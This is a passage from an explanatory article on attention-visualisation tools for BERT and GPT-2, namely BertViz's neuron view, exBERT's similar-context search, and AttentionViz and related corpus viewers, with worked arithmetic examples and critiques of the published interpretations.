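In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 has by far the largest products, so its cells for A and B would both be deep blue. Neuron 2 would have a white cell and a pale blue one. An analyst looking for the neuron responsible for the strong attention to B would probably choose neuron 1, which contributes 6 of the 8 points in B's score.

Neuron 1 has no effect on the weights because it adds 6 to both scores, and the softmax depends only on the difference between scores. Setting it to zero changes the scores from 6 and 8 to 0 and 2, but the weights stay at 0.20 and 0.80. Setting neuron 2 to zero instead makes both scores 6 and both weights 0.50, so neuron 2 accounts for all of the extra weight on B.

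The same holds for any number of neurons. The ratio between the weights on two tokens is

weight on B ÷ weight on A = e^(Σ qᵢ(kᵢ for B − kᵢ for A)/√d)

where the sum runs over the neurons i. A neuron counts only through the difference between its two keys. In the *q × k* column, an analyst should therefore look down the tokens for neurons whose colour changes, and ignore those that have the same strong colour everywhere.

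A viewer could make this easier by subtracting each neuron's average product over all attended tokens before choosing the colours. In the example, neuron 1's products would become 0 and 0, and neuron 2's would become −1 and +1. The weights would stay the same, and only neuron 2, which affects them, would be coloured.

In *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, Vig applied the neuron view to three BERT heads. Head 0 in layer 0 spreads its attention over the words of the selected token's own sentence. Vig saw that two to four neurons dominate the computation, with products that are strongly positive for words in the same sentence and strongly negative for words in the other one. Because these products differ between tokens, they can explain the pattern. If three neurons had products of +4 within the sentence and −4 outside it, the scores would differ by 24, or 3 after division by 8. Each word in the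 same sentence would then get e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of a word in the other. The first layer can already tell the sentences apart because BERT adds to each token a vector that marks its sentence.

In head 3 of layer 7, most attention goes to [SEP]. The keys of the two [SEP] tokens have large values at a few neurons and are close to zero elsewhere. The queries of the other tokens match them at those neurons, which Vig called "[SEP]-matching neurons". High query-key products for [SEP] alone don't show that the neurons match [SEP] specifically, because ordinary words could have high products there too. The distinctive keys of [SEP] make that unlikely, but an analyst should also check the rows of the other words.

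The third head attends to the next word. Vig found that many neurons contributed to this pattern, and that they differed depending on whether he selected token 2, 8 or 14. He explained that the head has to pick out one of BERT's 512 possible positions, which would be hard to do with only a few neurons. A list of this head's important neurons based on one selected token would be wrong for another.

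### A head whose attention fades with distance

Vig's main example for the neuron view is head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small. The head view shows this head's attention as a fan of faint, roughly even lines. The neuron view shows the weights in a column, and Vig described them as falling with distance from the selected token, a trend that was not visible in the head view.

Vig concluded that the head's attention depends little on what the text is about, because nearly all tokens have very similar queries. He also concluded that a small number of neurons are mostly responsible for the fading, because their products fall as the distance grows. He marked these neurons with arrows added to the figure by hand. He chose neurons whose products change from token to token, avoiding the mistake of picking the brightest ones.

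The similar queries only partly support the first conclusion, because the weights also depend on the keys, which could still vary with the words. But if every token has the same query, token 3 gets the same score from token 6 as from token 60, so the scores can't depend on distance. The head instead gives higher scores to later positions, which are also nearer because GPT-2 tokens can't attend to tokens after them. An analyst can test this by selecting different tokens and checking whether the ratio between the weights on token 3 and token 5 stays the same.

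The second conclusion is harder to confirm by eye, since many small changes can add up. Suppose four marked neurons each lose 0.5 per token of distance, or 2 in total. If the other 60 neurons each lose only 0.03, which is too little to see, they lose 1.8 together. The marked neurons then account for only slightly more than half of the fading.

Vig proposed altering the relevant neurons to control how fast attention fades. He suggested that a slower rate might suit a scientific text and a faster one a children's story, but he didn't carry out the experiment.

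The first is that the marked neurons control the fading in this head. Testing this requires only arithmetic on the queries and keys. In the invented case, the weights fall by 38% per token with all 64 neurons. If an analyst sets the four marked neurons in the query to zero, the weights still fall by 20% per token, so those neurons are not the only cause. The result should hold for many texts, and changing four randomly chosen neurons should have much less effect. The choice of change also matters, because adding the same amount to one neuron in every key would cancel out, as neuron 1 did above, and leave all the weights unchanged.

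The experiment would also have to show an effect on the model's output, because the other 143 heads can still use distant words and later layers may compensate for the change. An analyst could replace the distant part of a text with unrelated words and measure how much the model's predictions change, with and without the intervention. If slower fading in this head makes the model use distant words more, the replacement should change the predictions more when the intervention is applied. Testing the claim about scientific texts and children's stories would also require comparing the texts the model writes and checking whether they remain fluent.

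Vig and Belinkov used the neuron view similarly for a GPT-2 head that targets items in lists (layer 8, head 6). Their arrows mark some neurons that contribute to attention towards list items and one that helps focus attention on the first token. These roles are also hypotheses drawn from a single picture, and the same kind of experiment could test them.

### Neurons in models with rotary position encoding

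Comparing tokens doesn't fully solve the problem of reading single neurons, because the division of a score into neurons is partly arbitrary. In models like BERT and GPT-2, an engineer could rotate all the queries and keys of a head by the same angle without changing any attention weight. Rotating the vectors of the two-neuron example by 45 degrees changes the products from (6, 0) and (6, 2) to (1.5, 4.5) and (0.5, 7.5). The sums are still 6 and 8, but now both neurons differ between A and B. Training sometimes concentrates a pattern in a few neurons, as in Vig's heads with a few dominant neurons, but it doesn't have to. A pattern that looks spread across many neurons may be concentrated in a few after a rotation.

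BERT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. Many newer models, including LLaMA and Mistral, instead use rotary position encoding, which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between the two angles affects the score, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

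Take one pair of neurons that rotates by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token. Before rotation, the query and the key are both (1, 0), and the attended token is two places before the attending one:

| Position of attending token | Position of attended token | Product of first neuron | Product of second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.12 | −0.54 | −0.42 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

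Adding one word at the start of the text shifts both tokens by one position. The score doesn't change, but the first neuron's product drops from 0.12 to almost zero. An analyst looking at this head in the neuron view might conclude that the neuron had stopped contributing, although the head treats the two tokens exactly as before.

A neuron view for rotary models should therefore show one cell for each pair of neurons. It would also have to use the rotated vectors, because the products of the unrotated vectors don't add up to the model's score. Even then, a pair's contribution depends on distance as well as content. The pair in the example contributes +1 to a token's score for itself, −0.42 at a distance of two tokens, and nearly +1 again at a distance of six. Other pairs rotate much more slowly, so their contributions hardly change over a short text. If attention fades with distance, the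 cause may be the combined effect of many pairs rotating at different speeds, which is hard to see in a row of colours.

### Supported models and maintenance

The head view and the model view work with any standard transformer that supplies its attention weights in Hugging Face's format. The neuron view also needs the queries and keys, which Hugging Face's library doesn't return, so BertViz includes its own modified copies of the code for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT). The neuron view works only with these. On GitHub, iBibek asked for a LLaMA version in March 2024, but the documentation of version 1.4.1 still lists only the three models. The later viewer AttentionViz also uses queries and keys, but collects them from many texts.

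BertViz's sample code also doesn't show the attention of words that a chat model generates, because it runs the model once on a given text and shows only the attention within that text. In the discussion that iBibek started, MarioRicoIbanez asked how to see the attention of generated words, and eventually switched to Captum, a different tool. For a left-to-right model, an analyst can add the generated answer to the prompt and run the model again on the whole text. This reproduces the weights from the original generation, apart from rounding, because no token can attend to later ones.

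Vig published five releases of BertViz between February 2021 and April 2022, from 1.0.0 to 1.4.0. Version 1.4.1 followed about three years later, probably around the start of June 2025, and was still the latest release at the start of June 2026. The package index lists one maintainer. The tool remains popular, and about 8,000 users had bookmarked it on GitHub by June 2026, but some requests have stayed open for years, such as one from January 2020 for exporting figures as vector graphics.

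## exBERT and its search for similar contexts

BertViz shows how strongly a head links two tokens and, for a few models, how queries and keys produce the link. It doesn't show what the model has stored at the attended position, which is why the link from "Ivory" to "a" in the Zambia text looked like noise. Ben Hoover and Hendrik Strobelt of IBM and Sebastian Gehrmann of Harvard built exBERT partly to fill this gap. It combines an attention plot with a search. When the analyst selects a token, the tool looks through a collection of texts for words to which the model gave similar vectors.

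Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) argued in *exBERT* that analysts can draw faulty conclusions if they interpret attention without understanding the vectors the model attends to. Plotting those vectors directly wouldn't help much, because a strip of 768 coloured cells means little to a reader. Analysts can learn more by finding tokens with similar vectors. If the 50 most similar tokens in a novel are nearly all verbs, the vector probably holds information about verbs. In an expanded version, *EXBERT* (2020), they added that researchers who have run the standard grammatical tests on a model find it hard to come up with new hypotheses, and that an interactive tool can suggest some.

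exBERT's stated aim became more modest between 2019 and 2020. A 2019 demonstration was titled *exBERT: A Visual Analysis Tool to Explain BERT's Learned Representations*, and its abstract described the tool as helping to explain what each attention head has learned. The 2020 paper replaced "Explain" with "Explore" in the title and presented the tool as a way to form hypotheses that later statistical tests can check.

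### The attention view

exBERT's attention view has the same two-column layout as BertViz's head view, with curves in place of straight lines. Hovering over a token hides the curves of the others, and clicking keeps that selection in place. The analyst chooses which heads to include, and the curves then show their summed attention. Another switch hides special tokens.

A grid of blue cells sits beside each column of tokens, with one row per token and one column per head. The left grid shows the attention from each token in each head, and the right grid shows the attention to each token. An analyst can see which heads contribute to a curve without relying on ten repeating colours. Unlike BertViz, exBERT treats every input as a single sequence and can't separate the attention between two sentences.

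Hovering also shows the model's most probable words for the position under the mouse in BERT, or for the next position in GPT-2. With BERT, the analyst can also replace a word with a mask token, the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during training, and see how the attention and predictions change.

exBERT can store a whole set-up in a link, and Hoover and colleagues published one for each of their experiments. Readers of the BertViz papers see only the heads in the figure, whereas someone who opened one of these links could start from the published view and try the neighbouring heads.

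### How the search works

The corpus view needs a prepared collection of texts. Hoover and colleagues mainly used *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, along with a subset of Wikipedia. Preparation and search follow these steps:

1. A program splits the corpus into sentences, and spaCy, a library for analysing text, labels every word. The labels give its part of speech (such as verb), its dependency (its grammatical role, such as direct object) and whether it belongs to a name.
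2. The model reads every sentence, and exBERT stores the token embedding of each token after each layer. A token embedding is the vector the model holds for a token at that stage. If the model splits a word into pieces, each piece gets the word's labels.
3. FAISS, a library for fast similarity searches, builds an index of the stored vectors.
4. The analyst selects a token in the attention view, and exBERT looks up the 50 tokens in the corpus whose embeddings at the same layer are most similar.
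5. exBERT lists these matches in their sentences and draws histograms of their labels. One histogram counts the labels of the matched tokens. Another counts the labels of the tokens to which the matches give most attention.

For GPT-2 and other left-to-right models, the histograms summarise the token after each match.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

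The numerator is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |u| is the length of u. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 because they point the same way, although the second is twice as long. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and for vectors at right angles it is 0.

Storing the vectors takes a lot of space. BERT-base produces 768 numbers per token in each of 12 layers. At four bytes per number, the token embeddings for a short novel of 50,000 tokens take up 1.8 GB. The index for searching by head, described below, doubles this to 3.7 GB. exBERT also stores attention weights.

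The search always returns 50 matches, even if nothing in the corpus is very similar to the selected token.

The histograms also lack a baseline, since they count only the matches. Suppose that 30 of the 50 matches are verbs and 8 are punctuation marks, and that each category makes up 15% of the tokens in the corpus. Verbs are then four times as common among the matches as in the corpus, while punctuation is about equally common in both. An analyst should compare each label's share of the matches with its share of the corpus before drawing conclusions from the histogram.

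### Searching by head

Token embeddings combine the outputs of all heads and all earlier layers. Hoover and colleagues defined a second vector, the context embedding, to let analysts search by individual heads. For each token, exBERT scales the output of every head in a layer to length 1 and joins the results end to end. In BERT-base this gives 12 blocks of 64 numbers. If the analyst selects only some heads, exBERT sets the other heads' blocks in the query to 0.

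The ranking then follows from the cosine formula. With m selected heads out of n, the query has length √m, because it consists of m blocks of length 1. Each vector in the corpus still has all its blocks and therefore has length √n. The product of the two vectors is the sum of the cosines of the selected heads, so

score = sum of the selected heads' cosines / √(m·n) = √(m/n) × mean cosine of the selected heads

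Since m and n stay the same during a search, the tokens rank exactly by the mean cosine of the selected heads. But scores from different searches are not comparable, because a perfect match scores 1 with all 12 heads selected and only √(1/12) ≈ 0.29 with one.

Scaling gives every selected head an equal say, no matter how large its output is. In this invented case, head A's output has a length of 10 for every token and head B's has a length of 0.1:

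| Token in the corpus | Cosine for head A | Cosine for head B | Score if outputs kept their lengths | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

exBERT ranks token Y first. Without scaling, token X would be by far the better match, because head B's output is a hundred times smaller and would barely affect the cosine.

Giving each head equal weight helps analysts study heads with small outputs, which heads with larger outputs would otherwise obscure, but it also amplifies heads that do almost nothing. Hoover and colleagues note that special tokens often receive very high attention and act as a "null operation". If a head gives most of its attention to a token with a tiny value vector, its output is close to zero, and the scaling enlarges the little that remains. When an analyst searches with all 12 heads, several such heads may influence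 the ranking. Showing the length of each head's output before scaling would let the analyst identify them.

A context search also finds tokens that received similar content, even if their attention patterns differ. In the worked example for "The cat sat", the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A token that gives half its attention to "The" and half to "cat" gets an output of (0.5, 0.5), and one that gives all its attention to "sat" gets (1, 1). After scaling to the same length, the two outputs are identical, so the search would treat the tokens as a perfect match. The histogram of most-attended tokens would show that the matches attend to different kinds of words.

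A search can also mislead when the matches reflect the query's context rather than what the head has learned, as may have happened in one of the 2019 examples. Hoover and colleagues searched for "of" to examine head 0 in layer 2 of BERT, which they described as attending to the next word. The attention went to the next word in all 50 matches, which supports that description well. The word after the match was also often a possessive such as "his" or "her", and they concluded that the head had learned to attend to possessives after prepositions. But in their example sentence, "of" comes before "her". A head that always copies content from the next word would carry information about "her" into the position of "of", and the search would then return other words that come before possessives. Searching again from an "of" that precedes "the" would show whether the possessives appeared because of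 what the head had learned or because of the query sentence.

### A masked verb

In the main BERT example, a girl runs to a pub "to escape the din of her city", and a mask token replaces "escape". BERT has to work out from the context what kind of word is missing, and the search is meant to show when it does so.

At layer 1, the matches in the 2020 paper are mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". Hoover and colleagues note that these are the most common tokens in English and conclude that the mask's vector holds no meaningful linguistic information yet. But the set-up makes such matches likely. The corpus is ordinary text, and in the 2019 version they also removed special tokens from it so that every match would be a word with a label. An early mask vector therefore has no close counterpart in the corpus, but the search still has to return 50 words.

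The matches are not yet mainly verbs at layer 6, but they clearly are by layer 9. Searching by context embedding instead revealed a verb pattern considerably earlier. At the last layer, the matched tokens mostly attend to themselves or to the full stop at the end of the sentence. An analyst would learn almost nothing about the missing word from an attention plot of that layer, although the embedding search works well there.

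The layer numbers are uncertain because the 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper disagree. In the 2019 version, the same sentence yields some verbs at layer 5 and a clear verb result at layer 6, three layers earlier than in 2020. The 2019 version counts layers and heads from 0, while the 2020 paper mentions a head 12 in a model with 12 heads per layer, so it must count heads from 1. If it also counts layers from 1, that explains at most one layer of the difference. The 2020 paper uses the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, and the 2019 version doesn't specify which one it uses. Hoover and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. Head labels are uncertain too. In 2019, "layer 5, head 3" mainly picks out the main verb of a sentence, and in 2020 it attends to the "to" before a verb, so the label may well refer to different heads in the two versions.

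It's also uncertain what information the vector holds. In "to escape the din", the masked position follows "to", which often precedes a verb, so the histogram would show many verbs even if the vector recorded only "comes after *to*". An analyst could test this by comparing "The girl wanted to" and "The girl walked to", each followed by a mask. If the matches are verbs in both cases, the vector may record the neighbouring word without distinguishing its two uses. Hoover and colleagues found this kind of confusion in GPT-2. Several early heads seemed to detect the "to" that introduces a verb, but their matches also included "to" as a preposition, which suggests that they respond mainly to the word itself. The corpus search revealed this pattern, which an attention plot of one sentence wouldn't have shown.

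The 2019 version, which covers the heads in more detail, reports a search with all heads of layer 5 selected. The closest matches were verbs, and in 18 of the 50 the attention went mainly to the verb's direct object, as it does from "escape" to "din". Hoover and colleagues then tried to find the heads responsible, but no single head detected direct objects. A search using the six heads that attended most to "din" returned mainly objects of prepositions, although "din" is the object of a verb. A search using heads 6 and 9 did return the direct-object pattern, along with some determiners. The authors concluded that BERT detects direct objects at this depth through a combination of heads.

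The failure of the six heads shows that strong attention to a word in one sentence doesn't reveal what a group of heads generally responds to. The success of heads 6 and 9 is weaker evidence, because a layer with 12 heads has 66 possible pairs and 4,095 possible selections, and someone who tries enough of them will probably find one whose histogram shows the desired label. A fair test would keep the same pair and repeat the search with other verbs and objects.

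### Nurse, doctor and unchanged attention

The GPT-2 example starts from the sentence "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients." GPT-2 reads from left to right, so at "told" it hasn't yet seen the pronoun. Hoover and colleagues hovered over "told" to see what the model expected next, then replaced "nurse" with "doctor":

| Noun | Probability of "her" | Probability of "him" |
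|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90% | 6% |
| doctor | 18% | 68% |

When the sentence contains "nurse", the model assigns "her" 15 times the probability of "him". Replacing "nurse" with "doctor" makes "him" almost four times as likely as "her", so changing one noun shifts the odds between the pronouns by a factor of about 57. Yet the attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences.

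This measures bias more directly than the doctor and nurse example in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, which compared one head's weights and one continuation per prompt. Here the probabilities show how likely the model is to predict each pronoun, and the sentences differ only in the noun. The test still covers only one pair of occupations in one sentence, with a man as the visitor.

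The attention plot can stay the same while the prediction changes because it shows a head's weights but not the values they multiply. Suppose a head at "told" gives 0.5 of its attention to the noun and 0.5 to "told" itself, whose value vector is (0, 0). If the noun's value vector is (2, 0) for "nurse" and (0, 2) for "doctor", the head outputs (1, 0) for "nurse" and (0, 1) for "doctor". The lines in the two plots are identical even though the outputs differ. Such a head could attend to the person who was visited, whatever that person's job.

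Jain and Wallace showed for small networks that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. In the GPT-2 case, the predictions differed greatly even though the weights were similar. An analyst who looked for bias only in the last three layers would have found no sign of it, and might have concluded that the model treated the two sentences alike.

The example doesn't rule out a role for attention in the bias. Hoover and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and describe them only as "ostensibly the same", so they could have missed small differences in the weights. If they compared summed attention, a rise in one head could also have cancelled a fall in another. Attention patterns may also differ in earlier layers. By the last three layers, information about the noun may already have reached the position of "told", where later parts of the model could use it without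 any further change in attention.

Running the "nurse" sentence with the attention weights from the "doctor" sentence in every layer would help show whether the weights matter. If "her" stayed near 90%, the difference would have to come from the content the heads move and from the parts of the model that process each position separately. If it fell sharply, the weights would matter, and repeating the test one layer at a time would show where.

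### What fifty neighbours leave out

Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that exBERT gives statistics on a small number of neighbours of one token at a time, and that these don't necessarily show how a head or an embedding behaves in general. In a corpus of 50,000 tokens, 50 matches are 0.1% of the text, and the search chose them because they resemble the query. A head that links verbs to their objects in those 50 cases may do something else in the rest. The researchers recommend following up with larger-scale statistical tests.

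Choosing another corpus can also change the answer. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this with a related method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). For individual numbers in BERT's final sentence vector, they found the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four text collections. For number 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each result on its own would have suggested that the number had a clear and simple meaning.

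On average, Bolukbasi and colleagues found 2.5 different patterns per number across the four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the numbers. A coherent list is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction to represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together, and partly to the fact that the collections occupy different regions of the vector space.

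exBERT looks for neighbours instead of maximum values, and for tokens instead of sentences, so these percentages don't carry over. Both causes do apply to it, though. Neighbouring vectors tend to belong to similar words, which makes almost any list of matches look coherent, and a children's novel covers only a small part of English. Repeating a search on news articles, conversations and fiction would show which patterns depend on the corpus.

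The histograms can only show properties that are annotated in the corpus. One BERT head in the 2020 paper attends strongly from "she" and "her" to the name "Kim", which looks like pronoun resolution. Hoover and colleagues couldn't search for this relation because their corpus had no labels for it. They could only report that the head seemed to match pronouns to names and not to common nouns such as "woman" or "mother". The existing labels come from spaCy, which makes mistakes. If it labels a noun as a verb, the histogram counts the word as a verb, and an analyst will notice the error only by reading the matched sentences.

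The measure of similarity can distort the results too. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a handful of numbers dominate the cosine in several language models. They computed cosines for 500,000 random pairs of tokens, then removed the number that contributed most and computed them again. For BERT, they measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining 767 numbers could explain:

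| BERT layer | Variation explained without the dominant number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 6 | 34% |
| 9 | 22% |
| 11 | 5% |

At layer 11, a single number almost entirely determines which random pairs count as similar. Such dominant numbers often depend on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that these numbers dominate the models' predictions less than they dominate similarity, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than in GPT-2's.

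This can change a ranking. Suppose the query is (10, 1, 0) and the corpus contains X = (10, 0, 1) and Y = (3, 1, 0). X matches the query only in the first number, and Y matches it in the other two, yet X has the higher cosine, at 0.99 against 0.98, because the first number is so large. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors by subtracting each number's average over the corpus and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the first number has an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 3, and the other two each have an average and standard deviation of 0.5, the cosines become −0.33 for X and 0.20 for Y, so Y now ranks higher. In their tests, standardised vectors agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers, except the early ones of BERT.

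The measurements are of random pairs, so they don't show how many of exBERT's 50 matches would change. The verbs in the "escape" example suggest that grammatical information still affects the matches despite the distortion. But the distortion makes the two kinds of search harder to compare. One huge number can outweigh all the others in a token embedding, while the scaling in a context embedding limits each of the 12 heads to a twelfth of the highest possible score. Verbs may appear earlier in the context search partly because a single number has less effect on its measure. Repeating the token search with standardised vectors would test this explanation.

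### Running exBERT today

The easiest version of exBERT to use is a reduced one hosted by Hugging Face, which has only the attention view and no corpus search. In December 2025, Hugging Face's *exbert* page listed it as running. The full demo was at exbert.net. The project's GitHub page still linked to that address in May 2026, but it's unclear whether the site still works. The links to the published experiments open set-ups in exBERT's own interface, so they depend on a working server.

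Analysts can also install exBERT themselves, though the software is old. Hoover and colleagues label it version 0.9 and have never published a formal release. It relies on modified copies of two libraries, and the instructions refer to version 2.8 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which supported models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 but predates LLaMA. Corpus search works only for English, and anyone with a new model has to process a corpus first. Searching by context embedding also requires changes to the model's code, because the standard code doesn't return each head's output separately.

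Other developers have since applied the same idea to a news archive of 4.3 billion tokens, building a search by contextual word vectors to help annotators find training examples. It retrieves words used in similar ways but doesn't separate the contributions of attention heads. *LMdiff* (2021), a later tool that Hoover helped to develop, also picks out interesting phrases from large corpora, but it does this by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to each token. It can therefore find texts on which the models' predictions differ without examining their internal vectors.

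## Viewers that show a head over many texts

exBERT's corpus search starts from one token in one sentence, so an untypical sentence leads to untypical matches. Other tools start from the head and run it over hundreds or thousands of texts, because a pattern that an analyst has seen once may not be what the head usually does.

Looking at more sentences of the same kind doesn't reveal what else a head does. Suppose a head links pronouns to names in the 5% of ordinary texts that contain a suitable pair, and links commas to verbs in the rest. An analyst who suspects a pronoun head will write short sentences with a pronoun and a name. Ten of these would show ten pronoun links and no comma links. To find the comma links, the analyst needs texts chosen without the hypothesis in mind.

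### Corpus statistics for GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov used BertViz to look at single sentences in GPT-2 small and then turned to a corpus. They took 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and calculated statistics for every head on 10,000 of them. One statistic is the share of a head's attention that goes to a part of speech, such as nouns:

share for nouns = sum of the weights on nouns ÷ sum of all weights

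The sums cover all pairs of tokens in all sentences, except that they leave out attention to the first token. In the pattern for "The cat sat", the remaining weights are 0.73 from "cat" to itself, 0.67 from "sat" to "cat" and 0.24 from "sat" to itself. They add up to 1.64, of which 1.40 goes to "cat", so the share for nouns is 85%.

Over the corpus, head 0 in layer 9 gave nouns 43% of its attention, compared with an average of 21% for all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave that part of speech more than twice the average share. The five heads that favoured proper nouns most were all in the last three layers, and the five that favoured determiners most were all in the first four. A plot of one sentence can't support claims like these, because a sentence contains only a few words of each part of speech.

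Vig and Belinkov also measured how far each head's attention reaches and how widely it spreads. They measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and grows as the attention spreads. Heads that spread their attention widely tended to reach further, but head 1 in layer 5 had both the longest average reach in the model (14.2 tokens, in sentences that average 27.7) and one of the lowest entropies. Its attention concentrates on single words in repeated phrases, and these phrases often lie far apart.

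These averages can hide different behaviours. A head that gives nouns 43% of its attention on average may do so in every text, or may give them nearly all of it in some texts and none in others. Vig and Belinkov therefore went back to individual sentences, ranking all 100,000 by the head's largest single attention weight in each. The top sentences for head 10 in layer 10 contained acronyms. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", the head attends from "AM" to "Safety", which would help GPT-2 predict the next letters. Head 2 in layer 11 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia".

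Vig and Belinkov's table for the comma head lists the sentences ranked 1, 3 and 4, so even a ranked list can involve some choice by whoever publishes it. They also report that "most heads captured multiple types of patterns", although each table illustrates only one. All the sentences came from an encyclopedia, and Vig and Belinkov recommend repeating the analysis on dialogue and song lyrics.

Another option is to average the pattern itself. *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) can show a head's pattern for one text or its average over a whole dataset. Averaging favours heads that follow position. If a head always gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token, the average is also 0.9. If a head gives 0.9 of a pronoun's attention to a name, but the two words occupy the same pair of positions in only one text out of ten, the average for that pair may be as low as 0.09, so the second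 head looks faint even though its attention is just as concentrated as the first's.

### Queries and keys on one map

AttentionViz avoids this problem by plotting vectors instead of positions. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, described it as a kind of atlas of attention. For one head, it works as follows:

1. The model reads 200 randomly chosen sentences, and the tool collects the head's query and key for each token, about 10,000 vectors in all.
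2. It shifts and scales the vectors so that a short distance between a query and a key indicates a high score.
3. It projects the vectors from 64 dimensions to two or three.
4. It draws each query as a green point and each key as a pink one. The analyst can also colour the points by their position in the sentence.

The opening screen shows a small map for each of the model's 144 heads. Clicking on a map enlarges it, and clicking on a point opens a BertViz-style plot of the sentence it represents. The analyst can start with the shape that 200 sentences form on a map and then check individual lines in a sentence's plot.

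The second step is necessary because the model compares queries and keys by their dot product, and a high dot product doesn't guarantee a short distance. For example, for the query (1, 1) and the keys A = (6, 1) and B = (4, 1), the scores are 7 and 5. After division by √2, the softmax gives A a weight of 0.80 and B a weight of 0.20. Yet B is closer to the query, both in a straight line and by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), the measure Yeh and colleagues preferred.

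If the queries have an average of (0, 1), shifting both keys by (−5, 0) gives them the same average and solves the problem:

| Key | Score before | Cosine distance before | Score after | Cosine distance after | Weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 5 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The shift lowers both scores by 5, so the weights don't change. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the weights unchanged for any query.

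The tool also multiplies all the queries by a number c and divides all the keys by it, which leaves every query-key product unchanged. In GPT-2 the keys were longer than the queries by an average of 4.59, so without scaling the queries could appear as a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. If the queries have length 1 and the keys length 9, c = 3 gives both length 3.

Cynthia Chen writes in *Visualizing Attention* that, for each head, she and her colleagues tried seven values of c between 0.2 and 5 and picked the one for which distance tracked the score best among the closest 0.5% of pairs. She adds that it's unclear whether this is the best measure of a good map. Since c differs between heads, distances in different heads' maps aren't on a common scale.

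Yeh and colleagues checked the result with a rank correlation, which is −1 when a closer pair always has a higher score. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average over heads was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, so the GPT-2 maps are noticeably less reliable.

Even if distance on the map correlated perfectly with attention scores, it wouldn't show attention weights, because the map mixes tokens from 200 sentences while the softmax compares only tokens in the same sentence. A query may lie next to a key from another sentence, which the head can never attend to. It may also give 0.9 of its attention to a fairly distant key because the other keys in its own sentence are even further away. A short distance means that two tokens would match well if they were in the same text. To see actual attention, the analyst has to turn on the lines, which connect each token to the two tokens that receive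 most of its attention.

### What the projection distorts

A flat map can't preserve all the distances between vectors of 64 numbers. On a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from each other. With four, some pairs must be further apart than others. In a square, for example, the diagonals are 1.41 times as long as the sides. In 64 dimensions, 65 points can all be equally far apart, and the projection has to make some pairs look closer than others.

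AttentionViz offers three projections with different trade-offs. PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions in which the points vary most and drops the rest. t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters mean little. The correlations above use cosine distances, apparently between the full vectors, and don't show how well the distances on screen correlate with attention.

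One expert Yeh and colleagues interviewed liked the geometric patterns but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Some of the 20 language researchers who discussed T3-Vis with Li and colleagues had a similar worry about lost information. Both studies collected opinions after a demonstration but didn't test whether the maps led people to correct conclusions.

Some shapes did match attention patterns when Yeh and colleagues checked them. Several BERT heads in layer 3 form spirals. In head 9's spiral, the tokens run from the start of the sentence on the outside to the end on the inside, and the sentence plot showed each token attending to the next. Small clumps of points also marked heads whose attention follows position. The experts still wondered how much of the structure came from position alone, and suggested removing position information from the model to see whether the spirals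 disappear.

The best check on the projection came from an image model, which treats square patches of a picture as tokens. In one head, each patch's query and key nearly overlapped, far from all other points, and each patch attended only to itself. Yeh and colleagues then found a correlation of 0.94 between the two learned matrices that produce the queries and keys. That comparison doesn't involve the projection, so the projection can't have created the pattern.

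Most AttentionViz maps looked alike across datasets, but one shape appeared only with sentence pairs from a test of whether one sentence implies another. With those pairs, some later BERT heads arranged queries and keys in layers and attended mainly to the start, middle and end of the text, a pattern that two hundred Wikipedia sentences would not have revealed. AttentionViz also leaves out the value vectors, so it shows which tokens match but not what the head moves between them.

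### How HeadVis selects heads and texts

Luger and colleagues describe AttentionViz as the earlier tool closest to HeadVis. Both tools map vectors, but HeadVis focuses on the attention patterns of real texts and adds ways to find the right head, the right texts and the reasons for an attention weight.

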